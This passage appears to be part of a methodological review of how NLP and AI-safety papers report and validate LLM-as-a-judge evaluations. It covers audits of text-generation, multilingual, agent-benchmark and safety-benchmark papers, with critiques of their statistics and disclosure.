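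Judges have probably still replaced some human evaluation. Some of the 246 papers with a judge and no human evaluation may come from teams that would have hired raters a few years earlier. The presence of human evaluation also doesn't show how much was done. A team that once paid people to score 1,000 outputs may now ask them to check 50 and leave the rest to GPT-4, and both studies would count as having human evaluation. The regression is evidence against individual papers simply swapping people for judges, but it is consistent with judges taking over most of the rating work.

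Authors may also choose both a language-model judge and human raters for the same reason. For example, researchers working on dialogue have to evaluate replies that have no single correct wording, which makes both methods attractive. The association therefore does not show that using a judge leads a team to recruit people.

### How many papers compared the judge with people

Yang and colleagues had a language model read the 433 papers that used both a judge and human raters and answer whether the authors explicitly compared the two sets of results. They instructed it to answer "yes" only if the judge and the raters assessed the same items, the paper reported a figure for their agreement or correlation, and the authors discussed how the results related.

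The model found a comparison in 254 papers. What percentage this is depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Papers | Share that compared judge and human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with both a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |
| Papers with a judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| All text-generation papers, 2020–2025 | 3,334 | under 8% |

The middle row is the most useful for a reader who has a paper with a judge in hand: a little more than a third of such papers reported how well the judge matched people on the paper's own outputs. The first row describes authors who had already collected both sets of ratings, and even among them about two in five reported no comparison. (The paper gives the 433 as 12.3% of the 3,334, but the division comes to 13.0%.)

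The figure in the abstract, under 8%, is low mainly because judges were rare for most of the period. Its denominator includes 2,655 papers that had no judge to validate, many of them from years when almost nobody used one. Readers could easily misread the figure to mean that more than nine in ten users of judges skip human validation.

In 2025, 16% of all text-generation papers reported a comparison, twice the share for the full period. Since 46% of that year's papers used a judge, about 35% of the papers with a judge reported a comparison, slightly less than the 37.4% for all years together. The higher share in 2025 seems to come from the wider use of judges, as authors who used one that year were apparently no more likely to validate it than earlier authors had been.

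#### Papers that the question did not reach

The 37.4% may be too low even if the pipeline made no mistakes. The model searched for a comparison only in papers that had human evaluation of generated outputs. Some teams instead validate a judge by running it on a public dataset that already has human ratings and reporting the correlation. If such a team hired no raters for its own outputs, the pipeline probably recorded no human evaluation and left the paper among the 246 that nobody examined further.

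This is a legitimate way to validate a judge, and Yang and colleagues recommend it where a suitable dataset exists. It is weaker evidence than a check on the paper's own outputs, because Bavaresco and colleagues found that judges' performance varied with the property being rated and the source of the text. The audit does not separate papers that report such a check from papers that report no check at all. Even if half of the 246 papers had done this, which seems generous, about 55% of judge papers would have some human validation.

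The count is lenient in another respect. A comparison on 20 items counts the same as one on 1,000, and a paper whose judge scored five qualities counts even if the authors checked only one of them. A paper that found a weak correlation also counts. Of the 254 papers that reported a comparison, only some had a judge that performed well in it.

#### The 179 papers without a comparison

The remaining 179 papers used both a judge and human raters but did not report how the two compared. Yang and colleagues considered one innocent explanation, that the two methods might have covered different qualities. For instance, a team could have a judge check factual accuracy and ask people how engaging the text was.

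This explains only a minority of the cases. In 76.3% of the 179 papers, the judge and the human raters scored at least one criterion in common, so a comparison was generally feasible but not reported. If all of those papers had reported one, about 58% of the papers with a judge would have had a comparison, instead of 37.4%.

That is an upper estimate, because a valid comparison requires the judge and the raters to have scored the same outputs as well as shared a criterion. The audit's instructions were to classify papers that used different sets of outputs as having no comparison. The same word can also mean different things. The pipeline recorded 939 distinct criteria for judges and 1,412 for human raters, and many papers name a criterion without defining it. In the judge's prompt, "coherence" could mean that sentences follow logically, while in the raters' instructions it could mean that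 the text stays on topic.

Authors may also have made the comparison and left it out because the result was poor. A count of what papers report does not show which authors did this and which never made the comparison. A reminder would help teams that never thought of it, but teams that left out a bad result would need a reviewer to ask for it.

### Agreement on individual qualities

Yang and colleagues took the results of the comparisons from 70 papers that people had annotated by hand. They matched each paper's criteria to QCET, an existing taxonomy of quality criteria for language systems, and kept the criteria with more than ten reported values. Most of the values are correlations between judge and human scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

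The median correlation between judges' and people's ratings was moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, it was near or below 0.4, and results varied widely between studies. Judges' ratings also did not match people's on how useful a text was for a specific task. This agrees with the results of Bavaresco and colleagues.

A correlation of 0.4 is too weak to support fine distinctions. If the relationship is linear, the judge's scores account for 16% of the variation in the human scores (0.4 squared). If a judge with this correlation gives system A 4.3 for fluency and system B 4.1, human raters could easily rank the two differently, especially if the judge is also biased toward one system's style.

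The abstract describes alignment on these criteria as collapsing, which overstates the evidence. The values come from at most 70 papers with different judges, tasks and datasets, and for some criteria from not many more than ten results. Low correlations can also have causes other than a bad judge. Recent language models rarely write ungrammatical English, so human raters might give 95 of 100 summaries the top score for fluency. The correlation would then depend almost entirely on the other five, and it could be low even if the judge were seldom wrong by more than a point. Inconsistent scoring by the raters also limits how high the correlation can be.

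Selective reporting would bias the results in the opposite direction. Authors have a reason to publish a comparison that supports their judge and to omit one that doesn't. The published correlations may therefore be higher than those that papers reporting no comparison would have shown.

A good correlation with human ratings of overall quality does not validate a judge for fluency or usefulness. In published comparisons, researchers mostly check judges on overall quality and the correctness of outputs, and least on the qualities where the available evidence is weakest.

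### Differences between tasks

Yang and colleagues looked more closely at four tasks: dialogue generation, machine translation, text summarization and question answering. Over the six years, machine translation's share of papers shrank, while question answering grew fastest. Changes in the overall use of judges and human raters therefore partly reflect which tasks researchers were working on.

In question answering, authors still rely heavily on string matching, in which a program checks whether the answer contains the expected words. This works when the answer is a date or a name, but it penalises a correct explanation that uses other words. Judges are supposed to solve this problem.

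The team also tested which automatic metrics appear together with which quality criteria, separately for papers with a judge and papers with human evaluation. Summarization and dialogue papers share a default set. Their authors tend to report BLEU, ROUGE and Meteor, which measure word overlap with a reference text, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. These metrics appear alongside coherence, fluency and relevance to the input, whatever the paper's specific purpose. The associations were weaker in the other two tasks:

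- In machine translation, four pairs of metric and criterion had a statistically significant association. All four involved fluency, and all were in papers with human evaluation.
- In question answering, no pair was significant in either group of papers.

UniEval, a metric based on a trained model, had significant associations only in papers with a judge. Papers with judges and papers with human evaluation therefore also differ in their other evaluation habits, so a reader cannot attribute every difference between the two groups to the choice of judge or human rater.

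These associations are within whole papers, so they do not show that authors used a given metric to measure a given quality. The breakdown by task is also approximate because the pipeline did not record metrics and judges separately for each task. A paper that covers both translation and summarization contributes all its metrics and judges to both. "Dialogue generation" includes everything from restaurant booking to open conversation, and the need for human validation may differ considerably between those two.

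### Names and prompts of the judges

The pipeline recorded 783 distinct names of judge models across the four conferences. Papers at ACL used 22 judge models in 2023, 97 in 2024 and 309 in 2025. As the number of judges grows, validation in earlier papers becomes less useful, because an author is less likely to find a paper that tested the same model on a similar task.

The 783 names do not show how many papers gave a model version. Human coders were told to accept "GPT-4" and "Claude-3" as complete names, and "ChatGPT" if the paper gave nothing more. The fourth model also converted names to a standard form. It was told to distinguish GPT-3 from GPT-4, but it had no instruction about dated releases and may have shortened some to the family name. Counting versions would require going back to the papers.

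Yang and colleagues came closer to counting disclosed prompts. They also had the model record whether each of the 433 papers with both methods showed the exact prompt given to the judge ("yes", "no" or "partial"), and whether the prompt was in the main text, a figure or the appendix. The instructions marked this item as critical, but the published paper gives no total for it.

Such a total would be valuable because it would concern judges specifically, unlike the figures of 91% from Balloccu and colleagues and 49.1% from Ko and colleagues. However, it would leave out the 246 papers that used a judge without human evaluation, whose authors may have been less thorough in general. It might also miss some prompts, because authors often put them in tables, which the PDF conversion might have hidden from the model. The same instructions covered the number of items in each comparison and any p-values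 or confidence intervals, so the extracted data could also help show how often authors state uncertainty about a judge's agreement with people.

### The checklist for authors

Yang and colleagues turn their findings into a three-part checklist. First, they ask authors who evaluate open-ended text to treat word-overlap scores as secondary and add a metric that compares meaning. Second, they ask authors to name the quality each metric is meant to measure, and to avoid using word overlap as evidence for qualities such as factual consistency.

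The third part is about judges. Authors should report the judge's correlation with human ratings on a public benchmark if one covers the quality in question. Otherwise they should have people annotate a subset of outputs for each criterion and report a suitable measure of correlation or agreement. For sensitive criteria and those where judges match people poorly, they should rely mainly on expert human raters.

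The request for a separate check of each criterion follows from the results on fluency and coherence. Such checks are often feasible. If a judge scores three qualities, two people could rate 100 outputs on all three, which takes 600 ratings. The 179 papers without a comparison already had human ratings, so many of them might have needed only one more calculation.

The checklist's option of using a public benchmark is harder to defend as a complete substitute for checking the judge on a paper's own outputs. A judge may correlate highly with human ratings on news summaries from older models but not on medical summaries from a newer one. A small sample of the paper's own outputs would expose this problem, so the checklist would be stronger if it asked for both.

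The checklist is also much narrower than the 45 questions in *LLJ Cards*. It omits the judge's version, settings and prompt, as well as confidence intervals. A paper could satisfy every item without giving readers enough information to run the same judge again.

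## Judges in multilingual and low-resource language papers

A judge that agrees with human raters in English may do much worse in Nepali or Yorùbá, because its training data contained far less text in those languages. A paper can therefore report human validation and still leave most of the judge's verdicts unchecked. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLMs-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and Low-Resource Languages* (Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 33 papers and recorded which languages each paper's validation covered. Its figures cover only language models used as judges in the narrow sense. It did not count how many papers gave the judge's version or prompt.

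### From 650 papers to 33

The papers come from a fixed copy of the ACL Anthology dated 14 November 2025, which includes the main language-processing conferences, two journals and several hundred workshops. A program searched the title and abstract of every paper for three groups of keywords and kept a paper if it matched at least one term from each:

- for language models, "LLM" or "large language model"
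- for judging, "judge", "evaluator", "LLM-as-a-judge", "LLM-based evaluation" or "LLM-based assessment"
- for languages, "multilingual", "low-resource", "under-resourced" (each with spelling variants where they exist) or "underresearched"

The first two groups alone matched 650 papers, and adding the third cut the number to 49. Doğruöz and colleagues reviewed the 49 by hand and kept 33: one from 2023, 14 from 2024 and 18 from 2025.

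Of the 16 excluded papers, four used a model to label text directly, and six dealt with other kinds of judgement, such as moral judgements by models or people's opinions of model outputs. Two evaluated computer code or database queries. Another two deliberately avoided judges, one because of their low reliability in low-resource languages. The last two did not use language models and were picked up only because the program found the letters "llm" in the surname Fillmore.

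According to the abstract, only 33 of the 650 papers "mentioning LLM-as-a-judge" focus on multilingual or low-resource settings, which would be 5%. But 601 of the 650 were never reviewed, and many of those may be false matches too. If two-thirds of the 650 really used a judge, as in the reviewed set, the share would be about 7.5%.

The search also misses papers that use a judge without saying so in their title or abstract, probably a large number. Yang and colleagues read full texts from four conferences and found 679 papers that use a judge, more than the keyword search matched in the whole Anthology.

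The language terms would also miss a paper that evaluates answers in Hausa and calls the language only "Hausa". Doğruöz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search for language names or words such as "dialects", and that their search did not cover preprints or other venues.

### What they recorded about each paper

They coded each paper for how the judge gave its verdicts, what task it judged, which models served as judges, which languages the paper covered, and how its authors checked the judge. They give no figure for how often two coders agreed.

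About half the papers had the judge score or label outputs one at a time. Many had it rate several qualities separately, and fewer had it compare outputs. The tasks ranged from machine translation and summarization to language tutoring and medical advice in Romanian.

The survey classifies languages on a scale that Joshi and colleagues published in 2020, which runs from class 0, for languages with almost no data, to class 5, for languages such as English and Chinese. Doğruöz and colleagues treat classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. By this definition, 19 of the 33 papers (58%) cover at least one low-resource language, but such languages make up at least half of those covered in only eight papers. Excluding class 3, which contains languages such as Indonesian and Thai, reduces the 19 papers to 13.

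No paper covers an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered are Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá. Three papers describe Basque as low-resource, but they do not count as covering a low-resource language because Basque is in class 4, above the cut-off.

### Which languages the checks covered

An appendix gives the coding for each paper, including whether its authors compared the judge with human labels or with gold labels (the correct answers supplied with a benchmark). Adding up the entries gives these totals:

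| How the authors checked the judge | All papers | Papers with a low-resource language | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or gold labels, all languages | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Human or gold labels, some languages | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Human or gold labels, English only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Human or gold labels, languages not stated | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Internal consistency only | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No check | 7 | 3 | 4 |
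| Total | 33 | 19 | 14 |

Twenty-three papers (70%) compared the judge with human or gold labels, though the survey's main text gives 24 (73%). Either rate is nearly twice the 37.4% that Yang and colleagues found for text-generation papers that used a judge.

The search method probably explains much of this difference. Judging by their titles, at least ten of the 15 papers that checked every language are studies of evaluation methods. For example, Hada and colleagues (2024) ask whether model-based evaluators can scale up multilingual evaluation, and Watts and colleagues (2024) measure how well people and judges agree in ten Indian languages. Such studies have to collect human labels because they compare judges with people. They also tend to mention judges in the abstract, which is the text the search covered. A team that used a judge only to score its new translation system would be less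 likely to collect human labels or mention the judge in the abstract, so the 70% probably overstates how often ordinary users of judges validate them.

Three papers tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself. One of them, Devine (2024), had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers five times in different orders. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers kept the same rank in all five rounds. A test like this can expose an unreliable judge, but it cannot show that a judge is right, since a judge that always prefers the longest answer would be perfectly consistent.

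The seven papers without any check include two on Arabic. In the earlier one, Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated the MT-bench questions into Arabic and used GPT-4 to score the answers. As evidence of its reliability, they cited the roughly 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues had measured in English. They also had GPT-4 summarise its reasons for the scores and considered these reasonably consistent, but they did not compare any of its Arabic scores with human labels.

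Even the 15 papers in the top row do not always show how well the judge performed in each language. Dinh and colleagues (2024) had judges grade answers to science exams in English and German, and reported a correlation of 0.948 with expert grades. That figure combines both languages, so readers cannot tell whether the judge agreed with experts as closely on German answers as on English ones.

### How "validated: yes" can hide four unchecked languages

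Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *ECoh*, built a judge that assesses whether a reply in a conversation is coherent. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen1.5-Chat, some on English alone and some on English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. They compared the judge with human ratings from an existing set of English dialogue responses, so they did not test it against human ratings in the other four languages.

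An audit with a single yes-or-no question about human validation would record "yes" for this paper. Doğruöz and colleagues recorded the type of check as "human" and its coverage as "English-only", which shows that the check covered only one of the five languages. If the judge scored equal numbers of replies in each language, 80% of its verdicts would be in languages where nobody had compared it with human judgments.

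The missing checks against human ratings matter more because the models ranked differently when the paper did run such a check, in English. On one of the paper's other test sets, a multilingual version of ECoh clearly outperformed every other model. On the human-rated set, GPT-4 agreed with people best, followed by GPT-3.5, and the ECoh versions mostly came near the bottom. Good results on the other test set therefore did not predict agreement with people in English, and there is little reason to assume that they do in Italian or Chinese.

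Doğruöz and colleagues point out that checking a judge is least informative in English. Researchers have tested judges in English many times, and the models were trained on more English than any other language. Agreement in English is therefore more likely to overstate a judge's reliability in other languages than to understate it.

Ellinger and Groh (2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge how models interpret ambiguous references in English, Arabic, French, Chinese and Russian. The judge matched human annotations in 98% of classifications, but the annotations covered only English. A later paper could easily cite the 98% in support of GPT-4.1 as a multilingual judge, overlooking that it does not measure agreement in the other four languages.

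Sitaram and colleagues (2025) covered far more languages, 37 in all. They used three judges to look for misgendering in summaries, but compared only GPT-4o with people, and only in some of the languages. Cohen's kappa was 0.42 for whether a summary assumed someone's gender, 0.14 for whether it got the gender wrong, and 0.03, barely above chance, for its quality. This paper also counts as validated, so a "yes" can hide both unchecked languages and poor agreement in the checked ones.

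Researchers often validate a judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it picks the better one. In *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested judges and reward models (models trained to score answers) on material with the same meaning in different languages. They found that high pairwise accuracy does not guarantee language-neutral scores, so checking accuracy separately in each language can miss this bias.

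Suppose a judge gives good answers 8 points and bad answers 6 in English, and gives exact Swahili translations of them 6 and 4. Its pairwise accuracy is 100% in both languages because it always ranks the good answer higher, but a paper that compared average scores would conclude that the tested model is worse in Swahili. To detect this error, authors need to check both that equivalent answers get equal scores across languages and that the ranking within each language is correct.

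### Reliance on a single judge

The survey's abstract also reports a "widespread reliance on a single judge model per study". According to the main text, 16 of the 33 papers (48%) used judges from only one model family, and 11 used only GPT models. The appendix puts these counts at 15 and 10. The difference probably comes from a paper by Thakur and colleagues (2025), which used GPT-4o as its main judge and a Llama model to rate fluency.

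A family can include several models. Niculae and colleagues (2025), for example, tested three judges from the Gemma family on Romanian medical advice. About 13 papers (39%) relied on a single judge model. Reliance on one company was more common, with 26 papers (79%) using a GPT model, alone or with others.

Relying on a single judge is particularly risky in multilingual work because the best judge can change with the language. Cruz Blandón and colleagues (2025) compared four judges with human labels in five languages. GPT-4o-mini did best in English, while a Qwen model was slightly ahead in German, Spanish and French. One of the Llama judges was 6 to 8 points behind the leader in English but 8 to 16 points behind in the other European languages. A team that tested the Llama model only in English might have accepted it for the other languages too.

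Doğruöz and colleagues add that judges tend to overrate their own output. If only two or three models can write fluent Yorùbá, the judge may well be one of the systems under test.

Adding judges does not remove the need for human labels. Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) scored answers in Yorùbá with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but no human checked any of the scores. If all three models were trained on little Yorùbá text, they could make the same mistakes. A team with a small budget would learn more from 100 human labels in the target language than from a second unvalidated judge.

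### Do researchers overtrust their judges?

Doğruöz and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to overtrust judges in multilingual settings. They argue that judges are less reliable in some languages and that researchers use them there without checking.

Watts and colleagues measured GPT-4's agreement with people using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The average was 0.49 when GPT-4 chose between two answers and 0.31 when it scored answers one at a time, with especially low agreement in Bengali and Odia. GPT-4 agreed better with people on the ranking of systems, with a correlation of 0.76 between their leaderboards. A judge can therefore be usable for ranking systems even if it is too unreliable for individual verdicts.

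Two other results cited in the survey are less direct. A comparison of judges across 25 languages found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, but this measured whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages, not whether it agrees with humans. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. However, none of the languages in that paper is low-resource under the survey's classification.

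Judges have also done well outside English. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings of the overall quality of rewritten sentences consistently matched human ratings in English, Hindi and Bengali, while a small Llama model's ratings matched less well. Results in the same language can vary by task.

The clearest cases for the second part of the argument are the three papers that used a judge in low-resource languages without human or gold labels. One is by Okewunmi and colleagues. In another, Duwal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on such models' multilingual abilities.

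In the third paper, Thakur and colleagues took GPT-4o's preferences in 18 languages as the correct answers, trained a cheaper model to imitate them, and reported a correlation of 0.909 with GPT-4o. This figure shows only that the cheaper model copies the judge well, though a reader could easily mistake it for human validation.

These cases do not establish a general tendency. Of the 19 papers with a low-resource language, 15 compared the judge with human or gold labels, and ten did so in all their languages. Only eight of the other 14 papers made such a comparison. The numbers are too small to show that authors are more careful with low-resource languages, but there is no sign that they are less careful. Between four and nine of the 19 papers left at least one low-resource language unchecked. The exact number is unclear because some papers checked only some of their languages or did not say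 which ones they checked.

The survey concludes that validation "is still mostly done for English only", but its appendix does not support this. Of the 23 papers with human or gold labels, two validated only in English and 15 covered every language. Including the papers on Arabic that relied on English validation brings the English-only total to four.

Authors may also skip the check even when they doubt the judge. In the second paper on Arabic, Boughorbel and colleagues (2024) noted that GPT-4 sometimes struggled to evaluate Arabic stories, but used it without measuring the problem. They may have had no money for human raters or considered a rough score good enough.

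A sample of 33 papers can show that a practice exists and give examples of how it misleads readers, but it is too small to give a precise rate. The 70% could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. The papers are also not fully independent. Three of the ten without human or gold labels come from one workshop on counterspeech (replies to hate speech), and all three used the same specialised judge, JudgeLM. They may reflect a single decision by the organisers more than three separate decisions by authors.

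In their proposed checklist, Doğruöz and colleagues ask authors to state which languages they did and did not validate the judge in, and whether they used several judges or metrics that need no language model. They also ask for human evaluation of at least some outputs and a statistical confidence estimate in every language, along with the evaluators' language skills and expertise.

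## Agent-benchmark and AI-safety papers

No published audit seems to have measured how often AI-safety papers, or papers from the leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), name their judge's version, give its prompt or validate it against human labels. The closest studies provide only indirect evidence, because they count how many benchmarks use a judge or assess how much benchmark papers disclose about their evaluations in general.

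### Benchmarks at the main conferences

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS (2018–2024) and from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP (2020–2024). A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out most of those. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522 papers and kept 445.

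Of these benchmarks, 17.1% (about 76) used a judge for at least some of the scoring, and 3.1% used only a judge. Exact matching, in which a program checks for one correct answer, was far more common, at 81.3%. The rate for judges is well below the 46% that Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found among text-generation papers from 2025. This may be partly because benchmark authors can often choose questions with a single correct answer, and because the sample ends in 2024. The sample also leaves out papers that only use an existing benchmark, such as one that proposes a new training method and scores it on MT-bench.

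Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of the benchmarks had no judge, so the rate among papers with judges may differ. Human ratings contributed to the scores in 13.0% of the papers, or about 58, so at least 18 of the 76 papers with a judge did not use human ratings in their scores. In those papers, people may still have labeled a sample to check the judge.

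The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers independently, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 across 30 questions. The question of whether a paper used a judge is probably easier to code than many of the others, such as whether a definition is contested.

### The pilot audit of twelve benchmark papers

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser. The software around the model, called the harness, provides those tools and controls when the model stops. An agent's benchmark score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

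*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports of the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The scores, which came from different harnesses, differed by about ten percentage points. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not tell which score to cite.

The auditors listed the details a reader would need about an evaluation and checked twelve well-known benchmark papers against the list. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, and four introduced older benchmarks with fixed tasks, which the auditors call classical. The scores measure how much each paper discloses about its evaluation in general, not about language-model judges.

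The list has five fields. An auditor scored each field 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. A paper's overall score is the unweighted mean of its scores on the fields that apply to it.

| Field | Details it covers | Agent papers (mean) | Classical papers (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Versions of the benchmark and the grader, tasks used | 0.56 | 1.00 |
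| Harness | Version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling settings, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Categories of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The auditor used the paper and its public code repository, and followed written rules for distinguishing partial from full disclosure. For example, disclosure is partial if a paper says it used "the test set" without giving the number of tasks. It is also partial if a paper identifies a software environment only by a tag, since the maintainers can later attach the tag to different software. Full disclosure of the environment requires a digest, a code computed from its exact contents.

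All eight agent papers scored zero on cost, the weakest field. The breakdown of failures was the next weakest. No agent paper earned full marks for its harness, because none gave a digest of its environment. AgentBench had the highest overall score among the agent papers (0.70), and SWE-bench and GAIA had the lowest (0.20 each).

#### The version of the evaluator

Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked whether papers gave the version of the grader, which could be a language-model judge, but scored this only as part of benchmark identity. A paper that scored 0.5 for identity may have omitted the grader's version, the benchmark's version or the number of tasks.

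Even full marks do not guarantee that a paper gave the grader's version. AgentBench received 1.0 for its task counts, metrics and formula for combining scores, and the published explanation of that score mentions no version. (The paper's text says that all eight agent papers received 0.5 for identity, which contradicts its own table.)

Many graders are also ordinary programs. SWE-bench, for instance, counts a problem as solved if the model's code change passes a set of tests. A reference to an exact version of the code is enough to specify such a grader, but not a language-model judge, because the same code can call a commercial model that the provider later changes. The schema has no field for the judge's settings or for human validation, so a paper could score 1.0 in every field without showing that its judge was accurate.

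#### Limits of the scores

One person scored all twelve papers once. The sample was not meant to be representative, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers from a range of venues. The audit covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Later papers that report results on SWE-bench, for example, may describe their harnesses much better than the original paper did.

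The web versions of the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers failed to load, so the auditor worked from the abstracts and repositories. Both scored 0.30, and some of the missing details may be in text the auditor did not read. Without these two, the mean for agent papers would be 0.40.

The scoring was not entirely consistent either:

- SWE-bench and AgentBench both reported how they sampled answers and omitted the software used to run the open models. SWE-bench received 0.5 for inference settings because of that omission, but AgentBench received 1.0.
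- SWE-bench reported the computing time used for training and received 0 for cost because it gave no cost for running the evaluation. MBPP, a classical benchmark, received 1.0 for reporting training compute and emissions.

These inconsistencies barely affect the mean for agent papers. The mean would be 0.36 if both papers had received 0.5 for inference settings, and 0.39 if both had received 1.0. The inconsistencies matter more when comparing individual papers, because one such scoring decision changes a paper's overall score by 0.1.

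Agent papers scored higher on the harness field (0.44), which applies only to them, than they did overall (0.38). Removing the field would therefore lower their mean to 0.36, contrary to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that the field pulls it down. Agent papers score lower than classical papers mainly because of their scores on identity, cost and failures.

All the zeros reflected missing information, not false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that evaluation software record these details automatically instead of relying on reviewers to ask for them. This would work well for judges, because a program that calls a judge already sends the model's identifier, the prompt and often the settings, and could save them with the scores.

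### A scorer that failed its own check

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine setups on a public agent leaderboard to see whether models could have obtained the task answers. Two of the researchers independently made 117 judgments about the evidence and agreed on 90 (77%) before resolving their differences. The pilot audit has no comparable agreement rate, and its decisions about partial disclosure may well be at least as hard.

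The team also tested whether models could reproduce the accepted solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. A conventional program, not a language model, compared each answer with the accepted code line by line. The researchers checked this program much as one would check a language-model judge. They ran it on solutions to other problems, where it should find no match, and compared its results with labels that two of them had agreed on. While labelling, the two did not know which answers were for benchmark problems and which were for similar problems from outside the benchmark.

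The scorer failed its check because the human labels could not establish that it detected enough of the real reproductions. The team had decided that an inconclusive check would count as a failure, so they left the two hypotheses that depended on the scorer unresolved. For one of the two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scorer had found two matches with the correct solutions, and both were false. The rule would have been stricter if the team had specified in advance how many real reproductions the scorer needed to catch.

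A yes-or-no item on validation would hide this failure, just as it would hide ECoh's unchecked languages. Here the authors reported the failure and stopped relying on the scores, but others might report a weak result and use the scores anyway. Auditors would need a separate item to identify those cases.

### What reviews of safety benchmarks count

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks that test models for harms such as toxic language, bias and privacy leaks. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues as well as preprints. They coded benchmarks in batches until no new patterns appeared, which happened after 160, then added 50 more to confirm this. This procedure is good for finding the range of practices in a field, but the sample is not random, and the team describes its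 exact counts as indicative.

The review recorded, among other things, whether each benchmark used pass-or-fail scores, distinguished levels of harm and identified sources of uncertainty. It did not record whether a language-model judge supplied the scores or whether anyone had validated the judge.

The review found that 198 of the 210 benchmarks (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, including uncertainty about the evaluator. Most did so through disclaimers, and a sentence conceding that the judge may make mistakes was enough to count. Yu and colleagues add that benchmarks typically report results without confidence intervals. The 16.0% from Bean and colleagues is much lower because it required an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test, which tells readers far more than a disclaimer.

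#### Two judges examined more closely

Yu and colleagues applied their checklist to one safety benchmark, AIR 2024, as a worked example. The benchmark uses GPT-4o to judge whether models refuse harmful requests, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between the judge's labels and human labels. But it does not fully record the judge's settings or how the judge was accessed, and it gives refusal rates without confidence intervals. The benchmark fully met 7 of the 37 checklist items and partly met 15. Since a paper can validate its judge well against human labels and still omit other details, auditors should count each disclosure item separately.

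The team also built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. A judge scored all the responses and gave the same rating as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 59% to 88%. In one set of scenarios, the judge rated 12.5% of one model's responses below "good", compared with 9.7% for another model. The judge's errors could account for this 2.8-percentage-point gap, although in many of its disagreements with the expert, both ratings may have been on the same side of the "good" threshold.

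#### Surveys that list judges

*AICompanionBench* (2026) and a survey of computer-using agents describe how safety researchers use language-model judges, but neither counts how often papers disclose that use. *AICompanionBench* tabulates earlier studies that used language models to identify safety risks. Most of these studies used a single model, typically to show that a proposed method worked, and few examined whether the judge was reliable.

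*A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) names six benchmarks that use a judge and mentions checks against human labels for three of them: R-Judge, ToolEmu and OS-Harm. Recording validation was not the survey's purpose, so the other three may have had checks that it does not mention. The two surveys suggest that some safety researchers check their judges and many do not, but a percentage can't be estimated from them.

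#### Papers and developers' reports in EvalSafetyGap

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) combines a review of 373 studies with a separate audit of ten models. The review covers research published between 2018 and June 2026, including work on benchmarks, judges and safety testing. The audit uses model cards and system cards (documents in which developers describe their own models), public safety reports and independent evaluations.

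The audit assesses disclosure by model and developer, so a finding that a developer disclosed little about a safety test does not show how often research papers disclose their judges. The paper that introduced the test may describe the judge in full even if the developer's document does not. Ulurmak and Kurban also call the audit exploratory, and ten models would be too few for a reliable rate.

The review of 373 studies records each study's methods and metrics and, for studies of attacks on safeguards, the judge when that information was available. These records could in principle support a count of judges, but the review was designed to summarise findings, not to measure how completely papers report their methods. The 16% figure it cites comes from Bean and colleagues, so it is not an independent measurement.

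Ulurmak and Kurban observe that organisations use different judges and reporting conventions in their safety tests, which makes it difficult to compare models.

### Agreement no better than a constant answer

Raw agreement can make a judge look more accurate than it is when unsafe outputs are rare, and 79% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely mainly on the share of outputs that pass or fail.

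*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) introduces 18 items that test how a model interprets an instruction, such as whether it treats a quoted command as an order. Three models produced 54 responses, and one of those models judged all of them, including its own. The judge was given a description of the expected behaviour, which should have made its task easier.

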